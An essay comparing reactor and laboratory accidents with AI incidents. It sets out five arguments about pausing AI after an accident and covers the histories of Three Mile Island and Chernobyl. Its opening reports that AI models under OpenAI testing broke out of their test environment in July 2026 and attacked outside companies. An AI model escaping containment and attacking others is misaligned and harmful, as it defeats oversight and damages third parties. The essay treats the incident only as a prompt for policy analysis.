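# Nuclear and Laboratory Accidents as Analogies in the AI Debate

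## What the accident analogies claim

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. People have argued since about whether AI development should have stopped then. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to ask for a pause. *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* (Londoño, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, answered that the incident was a reason to build better test environments and keep going. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to halt its own model training. The company later said the pause lasted two weeks, according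 to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). By September, Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, were both calling for AI development to slow down, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

Much of this dispute relies on comparisons with two older technologies. Nuclear power had accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979), Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986) and Fukushima in Japan (2011). Laboratories and vaccine plants have let dangerous microbes out several times since the 1950s. A one-accident analogy uses how people treated another technology after a single accident to draw a conclusion about AI after an incident. Such arguments are a small part of a wider practice of drawing lessons for AI from older technologies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works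 that take lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorted them into four themes: the early years of the bomb, military strategy, international treaties and institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Reactor accidents mostly belong under the last theme.

### Five arguments

The accident analogies take five main forms. Each has at least one premise that people tend to leave unsaid, so writing out the premises and conclusion makes it easier to check.

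The argument for continuing:

- P1: One accident was no good reason to stop nuclear power or virology.
- P2: An AI incident resembles those accidents in whatever respects made stopping a bad idea.
- Conclusion: One incident is no good reason to stop AI.

*The Stories We Govern By*, a 2025 paper on the narratives behind AI policy, comes close to the nuclear version. It likens today's observable, correctable AI failures to the near misses from which nuclear regulators learned, but leaves open whether the likeness holds. Londoño reaches the conclusion without any nuclear or laboratory comparison. Nearly all the difficulty is in P2. Regulators could learn from a reactor accident because they were still in charge afterward, but many people who worry about AI describe the accident they fear as one that allows no second attempt.

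The argument from regret:

- P1: After an accident, a country stopped a technology, or came close to it.
- P2: Stopping did more harm than the accident.
- P3: Stopping AI after an incident would also do more harm than the incident.
- Conclusion: AI development should not stop after an incident.

*The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment*, published in March 2025 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes a version of this argument. It blames the backlash against reactors for a shortage of clean power that now holds back AI. P2 makes an odd comparison, though, because the accident has already happened by the time anyone decides whether to stop. The harm of stopping should be compared with the harm of the *further* accidents it prevented, which nobody observes. A stop can therefore look like a pure loss even when it prevented more harm than it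 caused, or like a success when no further accident was coming.

The argument from equal treatment:

- P1: The authorities would close a reactor or a laboratory after a comparable failure.
- P2: AI developers should get no gentler treatment than the people who run reactors and laboratories.
- Conclusion: The authorities should close the AI developer too.

The full version, with closure as its conclusion, is hard to find in print. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports a milder demand from David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and resigned in the autumn of 2026. He wanted AI companies to work with the care of a nuclear plant, with layers of backup and slow planning. Joe Borelli, a former New York City politician, drew on virology instead. In the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function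 failures* (2026), he approved of a ban on federal money for risky virus experiments and asked for "guardrails" on AI, but rejected a similar ban for AI companies. He therefore accepts the comparison without accepting equal treatment. P1 is a factual claim, and a risky one for anybody who wants closure, because if regulators in practice let the undamaged reactor next door restart after an inspection, equal treatment would let the AI developer do the same.

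The prediction of a halt:

- P1: A serious accident turned the public and governments against nuclear power.
- P2: People will react to a serious AI accident in much the same way.
- Conclusion: One serious AI accident will lead the public and governments to stop AI or restrict it sharply.

CNAS makes this forecast in the same commentary, hedged with a "could". Before July 2026, some AI security experts held a weaker version. They thought it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI" to make policymakers act, by which they meant regulation rather than a halt, according to *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026). A halt might also come from outside the country that had the accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that reactor accidents fed successful anti-nuclear movements abroad, for example in Germany and Switzerland.

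The prediction of no change:

- P1: Even a catastrophe left governments funding a dangerous line of research.
- P2: AI has far more money behind it than that research had, and its dangers are harder to demonstrate.
- Conclusion: Even a serious AI accident will leave development largely as it was.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI, based this argument on virus research after COVID-19. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, Soares (2022) pointed out that a pandemic had killed millions of people and governments still had not banned experiments that might start another. The argument does not depend on the pandemic having begun in a laboratory. American policy on those experiments has changed since Soares wrote, so P1 needs a date.

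### What people will do and what they should do

The argument for continuing, the argument from regret and the argument from equal treatment are recommendations about what people should do. The prediction of a halt and the prediction of no change are forecasts of behaviour, and a person can believe either one whether or not they approve of that behaviour.

What people did after earlier accidents is direct evidence, if thin, for a forecast, but only a starting point for a recommendation. Suppose a ferry company loses one ship, keeps the rest of its fleet sailing, and has no more sinkings over the next ten years. That record doesn't show that the company was right to carry on. If the fleet ran a 5 percent chance of another sinking every year, the chance of ten years without one would be 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. Ten years without a sinking would therefore be more likely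 than not, even under a risk that many passengers would have refused had they known of it. And if the company had tied up every ship, ten years without a sinking would not show whether the ships were sound. Deciding whether the company was right to carry on also requires an estimate of the risk it ran, some account of what the passengers would have lost without a ferry, and a judgement about how to weigh the two.

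People still mix up the two kinds of claim. "One accident will finish this industry" is a forecast, and it can be true whether or not the industry deserves it. "Governments never stop anything profitable" might persuade someone that campaigning for a pause is a waste of effort, but it isn't evidence that a pause would be a mistake.

Opposite forecasts can support similar advice. CNAS thinks the public might overreact to an AI disaster, so it wants safeguards in place before one happens. Soares expects governments to underreact, so he warns against counting on an accident to persuade them to act. Neither wants to wait for a warning shot, an accident that reveals a danger while doing limited harm. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) called the July incident one within a week of OpenAI's disclosure. One reader of Soares's post objected that a warning shot need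 not work through governments, since it can also lead researchers to do more safety work and companies to adopt the results. That seems right, and it makes "no change" a vaguer forecast than it sounds, because a company could rebuild all its test environments after an accident while the law stayed the same.

An objection to all these arguments is that AI is too unlike a reactor for the comparison to be worth making. Hatz replies that nuclear history can still supply concepts, examples of failed policy and a wider sense of what is politically possible, and that none of these requires a close likeness. This is a fair defence of studying the history, but it supports the three recommendations above less well. They apply a verdict on one technology to another, and Hatz grants that transferring policy directly requires close similarity.

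### Five questions for every case

An accident can affect the damaged reactor, other running reactors and reactors still on order in different ways. So people may be partly right when they say that nuclear power carried on after Three Mile Island, and also when they say that the accident crippled it. It helps to ask the same five questions about each case before drawing a lesson from it.

The halt after an accident may have covered one reactor unit, the whole site, every plant of the same design, a single line of research, or a national industry. "Stopping AI" could likewise mean stopping one model, all training at one company, or all development of the most capable systems.

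Who a stop applies to depends on who decides on it. An operator can shut its own plant, and scientists can agree among themselves to put off an experiment, but a voluntary stop binds only those who join it. A government agency that withholds grants affects only the people who depend on its money. A law or a regulator's order applies to everyone in the country but nobody outside it.

A moratorium, or pause, is a stop meant to be temporary. A phase-out is a planned permanent end to a technology in one country, usually over years. Either can turn out differently than intended, since a pause may last so long that nobody starts again, and a later government may cancel a phase-out halfway.

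A pause's restart condition is what somebody had to show, and to whom, before the work could resume. It could be a repaired valve, or a new safety review that an independent regulator had accepted. Some pauses have no such condition and end on a date or when the politics change. The end of such a pause is no evidence that anyone has fixed the problem.

The last of the five questions is what losses came from stopping and what losses came from continuing. By stopping, people can lose electricity, money and research, and sometimes lives, if they burn coal instead of using uranium or wait longer for a vaccine. Continuing exposes people to risk even if no accident follows, and any further accidents add their own harm. Engineers measure the accident rate of reactors per reactor-year, meaning one reactor operating for one year, so 400 reactors running for a decade make 4,000 reactor-years. This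 question is the hardest of the five because half of each answer concerns events that did not happen, and the argument from regret depends entirely on it.

### Biosafety levels and gain-of-function research

Laboratories that handle microbes work at one of four biosafety levels. In the United States the levels come from a manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health publish together. The greater the risk, the stricter the containment. According to a forum summary, *Biosafety Regulations (BMBL) and their relevance for AI*, the risk depends on how infectious the microbe is, how severe a disease it causes, how easily it spreads, where it came from and what the work involves. Where data are lacking, the manual advises safeguards stricter than may prove necessary. Level 1 is an ordinary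 teaching laboratory, for microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill. Level 2 covers moderate hazards such as salmonella. Level 3 is for microbes such as the tuberculosis bacterium that can cause serious disease when inhaled, and air flows inward from the corridor so that leaks stay inside. Level 4 is for microbes such as Ebola virus, which staff handle in sealed suits with their own air supply or through the gloves of a closed cabinet.

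Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The term describes the experiment, whereas a biosafety level describes the room and the working practices. In the broad sense, gain-of-function includes making bacteria produce insulin, but in policy debates it mainly means experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly. Scientists who do this work hope to learn which mutations to watch for in nature, while their critics fear that the altered microbe will escape. People also disagree about which experiments count. The American policy of 2026 lists seven categories of gain-of-function, and the biodefence newsletter *Five Things* (2026) complains that some of them seem broad enough to include routine work, such as giving harmless microbes resistance to an antibiotic. A claim that a government "banned gain-of-function research" therefore means little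 without the definition that government used.

### Reactor meltdowns and the INES scale

A nuclear reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms in a chain reaction, which operators can stop within seconds by pushing control rods into the core. The radioactive fragments left behind keep decaying and giving off heat, about 6 or 7 percent of the reactor's full power at shutdown and around half a percent a day later. In a large plant even half a percent is many megawatts, so water has to keep flowing past the fuel long after shutdown. If the water runs low, the metal tubes around the fuel overheat and react with steam, which produces hydrogen and more heat. Eventually the fuel itself melts, which is called a meltdown, or a partial meltdown if only some of the core melts. The danger to people outside comes from escaping radioactive material, not from a nuclear explosion. To escape, the material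 has to get past the fuel tubes, then the steel vessel around the core, and then the containment building, if the plant has one. The cause of a meltdown can be small. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island began with a relief valve that stuck open, in a plant where staff had worked around minor faults for years, as described in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026).

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) ranks such events from 1 to 7. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the Nuclear Energy Agency introduced it in 1990 so that governments could quickly tell the public how serious an event was. Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and levels 4 to 7 are "accidents", and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below it. The rating reflects harm to people and the environment, damage to barriers inside the plant, and failures of safety systems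 even when no harm followed, though a pure near miss can rank no higher than 3. The country where the event happened assigns the level and may revise it as more facts emerge. Only Chernobyl and Fukushima have reached level 7. Three Mile Island, which happened before the scale existed, is rated level 5.

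## Three Mile Island, 1979

The nuclear plant on Three Mile Island, in the Susquehanna River near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, had two reactors. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that sent water to the steam generators of Unit 2 failed. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to bring it down. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

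The operators did not know the valve was stuck open. Its light in the control room showed only that the signal to close had been sent, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979). President Jimmy Carter appointed the commission two weeks after the accident, and it is usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages. No instrument showed how much water covered the fuel, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. The operators relied on the level in a connected tank, which was high, and they had learned to worry about overfilling the system. So when the emergency pumps started automatically and added 1,000 gallons a minute, the operators cut the flow to less than 100. The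 Kemeny Commission concluded that if they had left the pumps alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open. Instead, the water sank below the top of the fuel, and about half the core melted.

Very little radioactive material got out, because the containment building held. The NRC estimates that the roughly two million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. Anyone standing at the site boundary throughout the accident would have received less than 100 millirem, roughly what a resident gets from natural sources in a year. One projection cited by the Kemeny Commission put the expected number of extra cancer deaths at 0.7, which means about a 50% chance that there would be none. Some 325,000 people in the same population would eventually die of cancer anyway. The commission judged that the most serious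 health effect was severe but short-lived mental stress. Some 144,000 people left the area over five days, many of them after officials wrongly feared that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor vessel might explode.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

Much the same thing had happened eighteen months earlier, in September 1977, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. A relief valve stuck open, and the operators misread the rising water level and interfered with the emergency cooling. They were lucky that the reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power and that they closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes.

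A Babcock & Wilcox engineer then wrote in an internal memo that the same event at full power would quite possibly have uncovered the core, and urged the company to send operators clear instructions. An NRC official and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, raised the same problem. According to the Kemeny Commission, none of these warnings reached the utilities before the accident.

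The near miss at Davis-Besse was a clear warning, and it led to a correct written diagnosis, but it changed nothing at Three Mile Island. This is a problem for the version of the argument for continuing AI development in which nuclear regulators learned from near misses, because here they learned the lesson only after a meltdown. The Kemeny Commission thought the failure was general, in that people raised and studied safety problems but nobody had to see them through to a decision.

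### What stopped and what resumed

Unit 2 never ran again. Workers needed until 1990 to get the fuel out.

Unit 1 was undamaged. Its owner had shut it down for refuelling before the accident, and the NRC did not let it restart until 1985, after long hearings that dealt partly with whether the company was fit to run a reactor. The Kemeny Commission had already found that the company lacked the knowledge and staff to run Unit 2 properly. The NRC also had other working Babcock & Wilcox reactors shut down in the spring of 1979, but these restarted within weeks or a few months, once their owners had made changes. Both sides can therefore cite the case when debating the argument from equal treatment, since the NRC kept a sound reactor closed for six years, largely because of who ran it, but let other owners restart similar reactors quickly.

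The NRC also stopped licensing new reactors so that it could first work out better safety criteria, according to an NRC letter from the period. The pause therefore had a restart condition, but the NRC itself judged whether it had met that condition. The pause ended for fuel loading and low-power testing in February 1980. In August, the NRC issued the first full-power licence since the accident, to North Anna 2 in Virginia. It issued more than 40 others over the next nine years, according to a short NRC history of the agency.

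The Kemeny Commission also voted on a broader halt, which would have stopped all new construction permits until the president and Congress had considered its report and the other investigations. Six of the twelve members voted for it, four voted against and two abstained, leaving it one vote short of the seven it needed. In *Supplemental Views*, Kemeny (1979) wrote that he very much regretted the result. The members considered three versions of a halt, and eight of them voted for at least one. The missing vote made little practical difference. In an April 1980 status report, the NRC (1980) expected to finish no reviews of construction permits until at least the autumn of 1981, and it issued no construction permits for the rest of the century.

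The commission did not rule on whether nuclear power was safe enough to continue, though people sometimes treat what followed as an expert verdict that it was. It wrote that its findings did not by themselves show nuclear power to be too dangerous to continue and expand, but also did not suggest that the country should build more plants aggressively. It left that question to politics. Carter answered it in December, mostly on grounds other than safety. In his *Remarks Announcing Actions in Response to the Commission's Report* (1979), he said that "we do not have the luxury of abandoning nuclear power", because the crisis in Iran had shown how dangerous it was to depend on imported oil. He endorsed the NRC's pause, but wanted it over within six months. This is a weak precedent for P1 of the argument for continuing, the premise that one accident was no good reason to stop. Carter thought the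 country needed the electricity, which is a reason to accept a risk but is not evidence of how large the risk is.

The plants that resumed did so under different rules. The NRC tightened the training and testing of operators, put at least two of its inspectors at every site, required evacuation plans for a ten-mile radius, and opened an office to review operating experience from all plants, which had been missing after Davis-Besse. In 1979 the utilities also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the NRC describes as the industry's own "policing" group. INPO sends teams, including staff from other companies, to inspect and grade each plant. It gives the grades to the companies' chief executives but does not make them public. The companies had a selfish reason to accept this, since the accident had shown that the worst-run plant could damage the business of all the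 others.

Unit 1 ran for another 34 years. Its owner closed it in September 2019 for economic reasons, according to Insurance Journal's *Shut Three Mile Island Nuclear Plant May Restart in 2027, Owner Says* (2025). In September 2024 the current owner, Constellation, agreed to supply power to Microsoft's data centres for 20 years and began preparing to reopen Unit 1 as the Crane Clean Energy Center. The company first planned to restart it in 2028 but later moved the date up to 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *Crane Clean Energy Centre on track for ahead-of-schedule restart* (2025).

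The plant's grid connection then became the main doubt. The grid operator's analysis suggested that the plant might not be connected until 2031 (Nuclear News, *Constellation seeks FERC help with Crane restart*, 2026). On 1 June 2026 the federal energy regulator granted a waiver that probably eases this problem (Nuclear News, *FERC approves Constellation waiver request on Crane restart*, 2026). Eight days later the NRC found that a restart would have no significant environmental impact, but it had yet to approve the restart itself, and Constellation was aiming to produce power before the end of 2027 (Acharya, *Three Mile Island restart closes in on NRC approval*, 2026). By mid-June the plant had more than 550 full-time employees, about 145 of whom had worked there before 2019 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

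### Whether the accident ended American reactor construction

The yearly counts in the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* don't match the usual story that Americans were building reactors rapidly until Three Mile Island and then stopped.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Full-power licences issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 6 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 15 |
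| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 15 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 2 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 4 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 2 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 4 |
| 1983 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 1984 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1985 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| 1986–1996 | 0 | 9 | 23 |

Utilities ordered 108 reactors from 1972 to 1974. In the next four years they ordered 13 and cancelled 37. Orders collapsed in 1975, four years before the accident, so the accident cannot have caused the collapse.

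Financial problems and slower growth in demand explain most of the delays and cancellations. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* reports that utilities postponed about half of all their nuclear projects in the second half of 1974, citing worsening finances and lower forecasts of demand. American electricity use had been doubling about every ten years, and utilities had ordered reactors to match. After the 1973 oil crisis it grew much more slowly, so utilities no longer needed plants they had ordered on the old forecasts. Power Magazine's *A Brief History of Abandoned U.S. Nuclear Projects* also cites competition from coal and refusals by state authorities.

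High interest rates made things worse, because a reactor earns nothing while it is under construction. Over ten years with no payments, a dollar borrowed at 5 percent grows to a debt of $1.63, compared with $4.05 at 15 percent. American banks charged even their best customers more than 15 percent for much of 1980 and 1981. Rates that high came too late to explain what happened in 1975, but they are a rival explanation for the cancellations of 1980 to 1982, which people tend to attribute to the accident.

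Reactor construction continued. When the Kemeny Commission reported, 72 reactors were operating and another 92 had construction permits. The NRC licensed 51 of those 92 for full power between 1980 and 1996. Another, Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee, did not get its licence until October 2015, 42 years after TVA broke ground, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Issues Watts Bar 2 Nuclear Power Plant Operating License* (2015). The number of operable reactors rose from 69 at the end of 1979 to a peak of 112 in 1990, and their annual electricity output more than doubled.

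The accident may still have harmed the industry. Utilities cancelled 48 orders from 1979 to 1982, up from 37 in the previous four years, even though they had fewer orders left to cancel. Nuclear output fell by 9 percent between 1978 and 1980. Within a week of the accident, The Press' *Blow to Carter scheme* (1979) reported that a bill in Congress to speed up licensing had lost its chance of passing that year.

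The new rules also applied to reactors that companies had already half built, though it is hard to say how much they added to the cost. Watts Bar 1 had a projected cost of $370 million when construction began in 1973, and it had reached $6.8 billion by the time it got a low-power licence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Wins Low-Power License*. That increase includes years of inflation and interest, as well as a long delay after employees raised safety concerns in 1985. TVA stopped work on its Bellefonte plant in Alabama in 1988, with one reactor 88 percent complete, because demand for power was falling, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Extends Bellefonte Construction Permit, Issues Conditions for North Anna Restart*.

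Shoreham, on Long Island, is the clearest case of a reactor lost to the accident. After 1979 a plant could not open without an evacuation plan, and the NRC had no power to make a state help write one. New York refused to help, saying that nobody could evacuate Long Island in time. The owner finished the reactor and had a full-power licence by April 1989, but then agreed with the state never to operate it commercially. Massachusetts tried the same tactic against Seabrook, just over the border in New Hampshire. Its governor, Michael Dukakis, cited Chernobyl more than Three Mile Island. The NRC changed its rule in 1988 so that it could assess a plan written by the utility alone, and Seabrook opened.

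Reactor orders had nearly stopped before the accident, so the accident did not end them. It probably made some half-built reactors harder to finish, and it may have kept orders from recovering when demand picked up. The second effect could be the larger one, but it cannot be measured from the yearly counts because they do not include what utilities would have ordered in the 1980s without the accident.

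The argument from regret depends on why utilities gave up on reactors. If they did so mainly because of money and demand, then overreaction to the accident does not explain most of the clean electricity that the United States went without, though it may explain some. Anyone who wants to use the American case needs to estimate that part instead of counting every reactor that was never built.

### Sweden's referendum

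In Sweden the accident led more directly to a decision to phase out nuclear power. The Social Democrats, then the largest party, had opposed a referendum on nuclear power but changed their minds within days of the accident. The referendum, held in March 1980, offered three options, all of which ended in a phase-out. Two of them allowed the country to finish the reactors it was building and run them for their working lives, and together these won about 58 percent of the vote. The third, which would have closed every reactor within ten years, won about 39 percent. Parliament then set 2010 as the end date.

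Sweden had six reactors running at the time of the vote. It then opened six more, the last two in 1985. Parliament dropped the 2010 deadline in 1997, and the phase-out policy led to only two closures, in 1999 and 2005. In 2010 Parliament voted to let companies replace old reactors at existing sites, and from 2024 it removed the limits on the number and location of reactors. By then companies had closed four more old reactors, mainly because the reactors were losing money, which left six in operation.

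Sweden supports the prediction of a halt better than the United States does in one respect, because a foreign accident that hurt nobody in Sweden led the country to decide to end nuclear power. But the decision gave the industry 30 years, and later parliaments reversed it before most of the phase-out had happened. Anyone who predicted in 1980 that Sweden would give up nuclear power would have been wrong, even though the country voted to do so.

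### What people in the AI debate take from it

The best-known use of the accident in the AI debate is a 2022 post by lc, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. In *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, lc argued against the view that governments would shrug off an AI disaster as they had, in lc's opinion, shrugged off COVID-19. The argument goes roughly like this:

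- P1: People regard a pandemic as a natural event, so they have no industry to blame for it.
- P2: A reactor accident does have an industry to blame. After Three Mile Island, activists got nuclear power regulated until new plants made no economic sense, though the accident had not conclusively killed anybody.
- P3: An AI disaster would also have a company to blame, and the public already dislikes big technology companies.
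- Conclusion: A major AI disaster would lead to a near shutdown of AI research.

The part of P2 about blame is well supported. Few accidents have had such a large political effect while doing so little physical harm. The economic part is mostly wrong, because utilities had largely stopped ordering reactors by 1975, before the accident could have changed any rules. lc also wrote that nuclear scientists had called a meltdown impossible. The NRC says in its history that neither regulators nor the industry had claimed this, though they had thought a severe accident was so unlikely that it was almost incredible.

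Several readers objected in the replies. One pointed out that the regulation fell on civilian reactors and left military nuclear work almost untouched, so an AI equivalent might keep the public from buying powerful chips while the laboratories carried on. Another agreed that a large disaster would bring strong rules but doubted that a small one would, and thought small ones more likely. lc accepted that blame was one of several factors. The doubt about small disasters is fair, but Three Mile Island is evidence against it, because it brought strong rules despite being small by any count of deaths.

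Trevor Klee made a similar forecast in an essay for a prize on the future of AI. Klee predicted that some middling AI would have a well-publicised mishap, and that the resulting regulation would delay human-level AI by decades. The essay says a Westinghouse executive quoted in the press ten days before the accident was speaking at the absolute peak of the industry. But reactor orders had peaked in 1973, and in 1978 American utilities ordered two reactors and cancelled thirteen. Klee's claim that the NRC authorised no new reactor construction for about three decades is better supported, but counting from 1979 makes the accident look like the cause of a decline that had begun four years earlier.

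That history suggests a condition both forecasts leave out, which is that the industry was already losing customers when the accident happened. Nobody had to ban new reactors in the United States because hardly anyone was trying to buy one, and companies that had already invested in a reactor usually finished it. AI in 2026 is closer to nuclear power in 1973. Demand is so strong that one customer is paying to restart Unit 1 to power its data centres. An accident might still lead governments to stop AI development, but they would have to do so despite strong demand, and Three Mile Island is no evidence that they would succeed.

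Why this accident had political effects when others did not is a separate question, and perhaps a more useful one for people preparing for an AI accident. Davis-Besse had the same valve failure and drew almost no public notice. In 1975 a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, looking for air leaks with a lighted candle, started a fire that burned for over seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment. The fire hurt the industry's image, but the reaction was far weaker than in 1979.

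Three Mile Island had several things that these lacked. The danger lasted for days, and officials contradicted each other about it in public. *The China Syndrome*, a film about the cover-up of a near-meltdown, had opened twelve days before. After a decade of disputes over radiation, waste and the heating of rivers, a large anti-nuclear movement was also ready to use the accident, and it had allies among environmentalists and opponents of nuclear weapons. According to Klee, some 65,000 people protested in Washington that May and 200,000 in New York in September. We can't tell from a single case which of these factors mattered most, but they make it doubtful that the size of an AI accident will be a good guide to the size of the response.

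The CNAS commentary of 2025 uses Three Mile Island as its first example of a backlash. It says that the accident shattered the optimism of the early 1970s, that nearly two-thirds of Americans opposed expanding nuclear power by 1984, and that one statistical analysis associates the accident with a 72 percent decline in reactor construction worldwide. Support did drop, but the decline began before the accident. The NRC dates growing distrust of the regulator and falling support for nuclear power to the summer of 1971 at the latest. After the accident, one series of polls found for the first time that more people opposed building new reactors than supported it, but polls also found that the public did not want to close existing ones. The 72 percent figure is an association, and in the United States, at least, reactor orders had already fallen by about 90 percent before the accident.

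The commentary's recommendations are better supported than its historical account. The full text, published by Just Security (2025), recommends a central federal system for reporting AI incidents and a government with enough expertise to understand them. Davis-Besse is a good argument for both. The people who understood the fault in 1978 had no reliable way to warn the operators who needed to know, and the NRC created one only after the accident.

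The security experts had expected that it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI" to move policymakers, and the original accident did move them quickly. Within two weeks there was a presidential commission, which took more than 150 sworn depositions and reported in six months. But the government of 1979 also had a regulator, the NRC, whose permission every new reactor needed, and which could pause licensing for the entire industry by withholding approval.

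American AI policy had nothing comparable in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. An executive order of early June had invited companies to submit new models for testing before release, but expressly stated that this was not a licensing requirement, as Kahn and Forlini reported. The government still had some power, since later that same week it used export controls to force Anthropic to take two models offline for about two weeks. The White House was also reviewing a proposal for a self-regulatory body for the most advanced AI. INPO is an encouraging precedent for such a body, but it has always worked alongside a regulator that can shut a plant down.

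## Chernobyl, 1986

In the early hours of 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a turbine at Unit 4 could, as it slowed down, still power the cooling pumps until the emergency diesel generators started. The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which water cools the fuel and graphite slows the neutrons, which keeps the chain reaction going. In most Western reactors water does both jobs, so the reaction dies down if the water boils away. In an RBMK the graphite remains, and because water also absorbs neutrons, more steam can speed up the reaction, an effect called a positive void coefficient.

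The operators had let the power fall very low and had withdrawn nearly all the control rods, which made the effect much stronger. When they triggered a shutdown, the graphite sections at the lower ends of the rods pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly sped up the reaction there. Power rose to about 100 times the reactor's rated capacity, according to *RBMK Reactors*, a technical guide from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. The reactor blew apart. It had no Western-style containment building. The graphite burned for days, and the smoke carried radioactive material across Europe.

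The operators did not know that the rods could have this effect. Soviet engineers had noticed it in 1983, during start-up tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, and the designers told the other plants. But nobody had fixed the rods by 1986, so this correct warning, like the one from Davis-Besse, did not prevent an accident.

### How many people died

The explosion killed two or three people, depending on the source. Another 134 emergency workers developed radiation sickness, which killed 28 of them within four months, according to *Importance of Engaging in Dialogue with the Population After a Nuclear Accident*. By 2005 doctors had diagnosed more than 6,000 thyroid cancers in people exposed as children, very few of them fatal. Estimates of the eventual death toll range from about 4,000 to 93,000 and consist mostly of forecast deaths from other cancers.

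Much of the difference between estimates of the death toll comes from who is included. The estimate of 4,000 in WHO's *Chernobyl* covers only the nearly 600,000 most exposed people. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *consequences for health*, these were 200,000 emergency and recovery workers, 116,000 evacuees and 270,000 residents of the most contaminated areas. United Nations reports added 5,000 deaths among people in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine who received lower doses. A study that went beyond those three countries estimated 16,000 deaths. The figure of 93,000, for the whole of Europe, comes from *The Chernobyl death toll*, a survey of the estimates by the anti-nuclear group WISE International.

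The rest of the difference comes from the assumed risk of small doses. The Ecologist's *Chernobyl*, an opinion piece, adds up everyone's exposure over 50 years to get 600,000 person-sieverts, then multiplies by 0.10 fatal cancers per sievert to get 60,000 deaths. Some scientists halve the risk factor for small doses received slowly, which gives 30,000. Both calculations assume that harm is proportional to dose, even at very small doses. If very small doses do no harm, many of the predicted deaths will not happen.

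Health records can't settle the question. If one in four of the 600,000 most exposed people would die of cancer anyway, that is about 150,000 deaths, and 4,000 more would be an increase of less than 3 percent. *Cancers after Chornobyl* studied 360,700 people from contaminated parts of Ukraine and found 450 thyroid cancers where about 348 were expected, but no overall excess of solid cancers.

### The plant went back to work

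The worst reactor accident in history did not close its own site. The other three reactors all restarted within 20 months.

| Unit | Stopped after the accident | Restarted | Stopped for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 April 1986 | 1 October 1986 | 30 November 1996 |
| 2 | 27 April 1986 | 5 November 1986 | 11 October 1991 |
| 3 | 26 April 1986 | 4 December 1987 | 15 December 2000 |
| 4 | Exploded on 26 April 1986 | – | – |

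Western experts had predicted that Unit 3, which shared equipment with the destroyed reactor, would never run again. The plant's director told Pravda in October 1986 that workers would also finish Units 5 and 6, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 New Reactors Will Be Completed at Chernobyl, Pravda Reports*, but they never did. The plant still generated more electricity after the accident (158.6 billion kilowatt-hours) than before it (150.2 billion), according to its own history, Chornobyl NPP's *Post-accident operation and shutdown*.

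The plant describes the conditions for the restarts in *Power Units commissioning after the accident*. Workers decontaminated the buildings, cut the cables and pipes between Units 3 and 4, and put up a wall of concrete and lead. Units 1 and 2 had to meet the requirements for a newly built reactor, and staff raised their power in stages. A July 1986 order banned research and experiments on running reactors. Any unusual test needed approval from the plant's technical council, under its chief engineer. But the state, which decided when the reactors were safe enough, also needed their electricity.

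The plant closed gradually, mostly for reasons that arose after the accident. A turbine fire in 1991 permanently shut down Unit 2. In December 1995 Ukraine signed a memorandum with the G7 countries and the European Commission that committed it to closing the whole plant, and Western governments promised money to help. In the meantime, when inspectors found flawed pipe welds in Unit 3 and a routine outage stretched to about ten months, Sweden's nuclear inspectorate called for the reactor to stay shut, but Ukraine's regulator let it restart, as Nuclear Engineering International reported.

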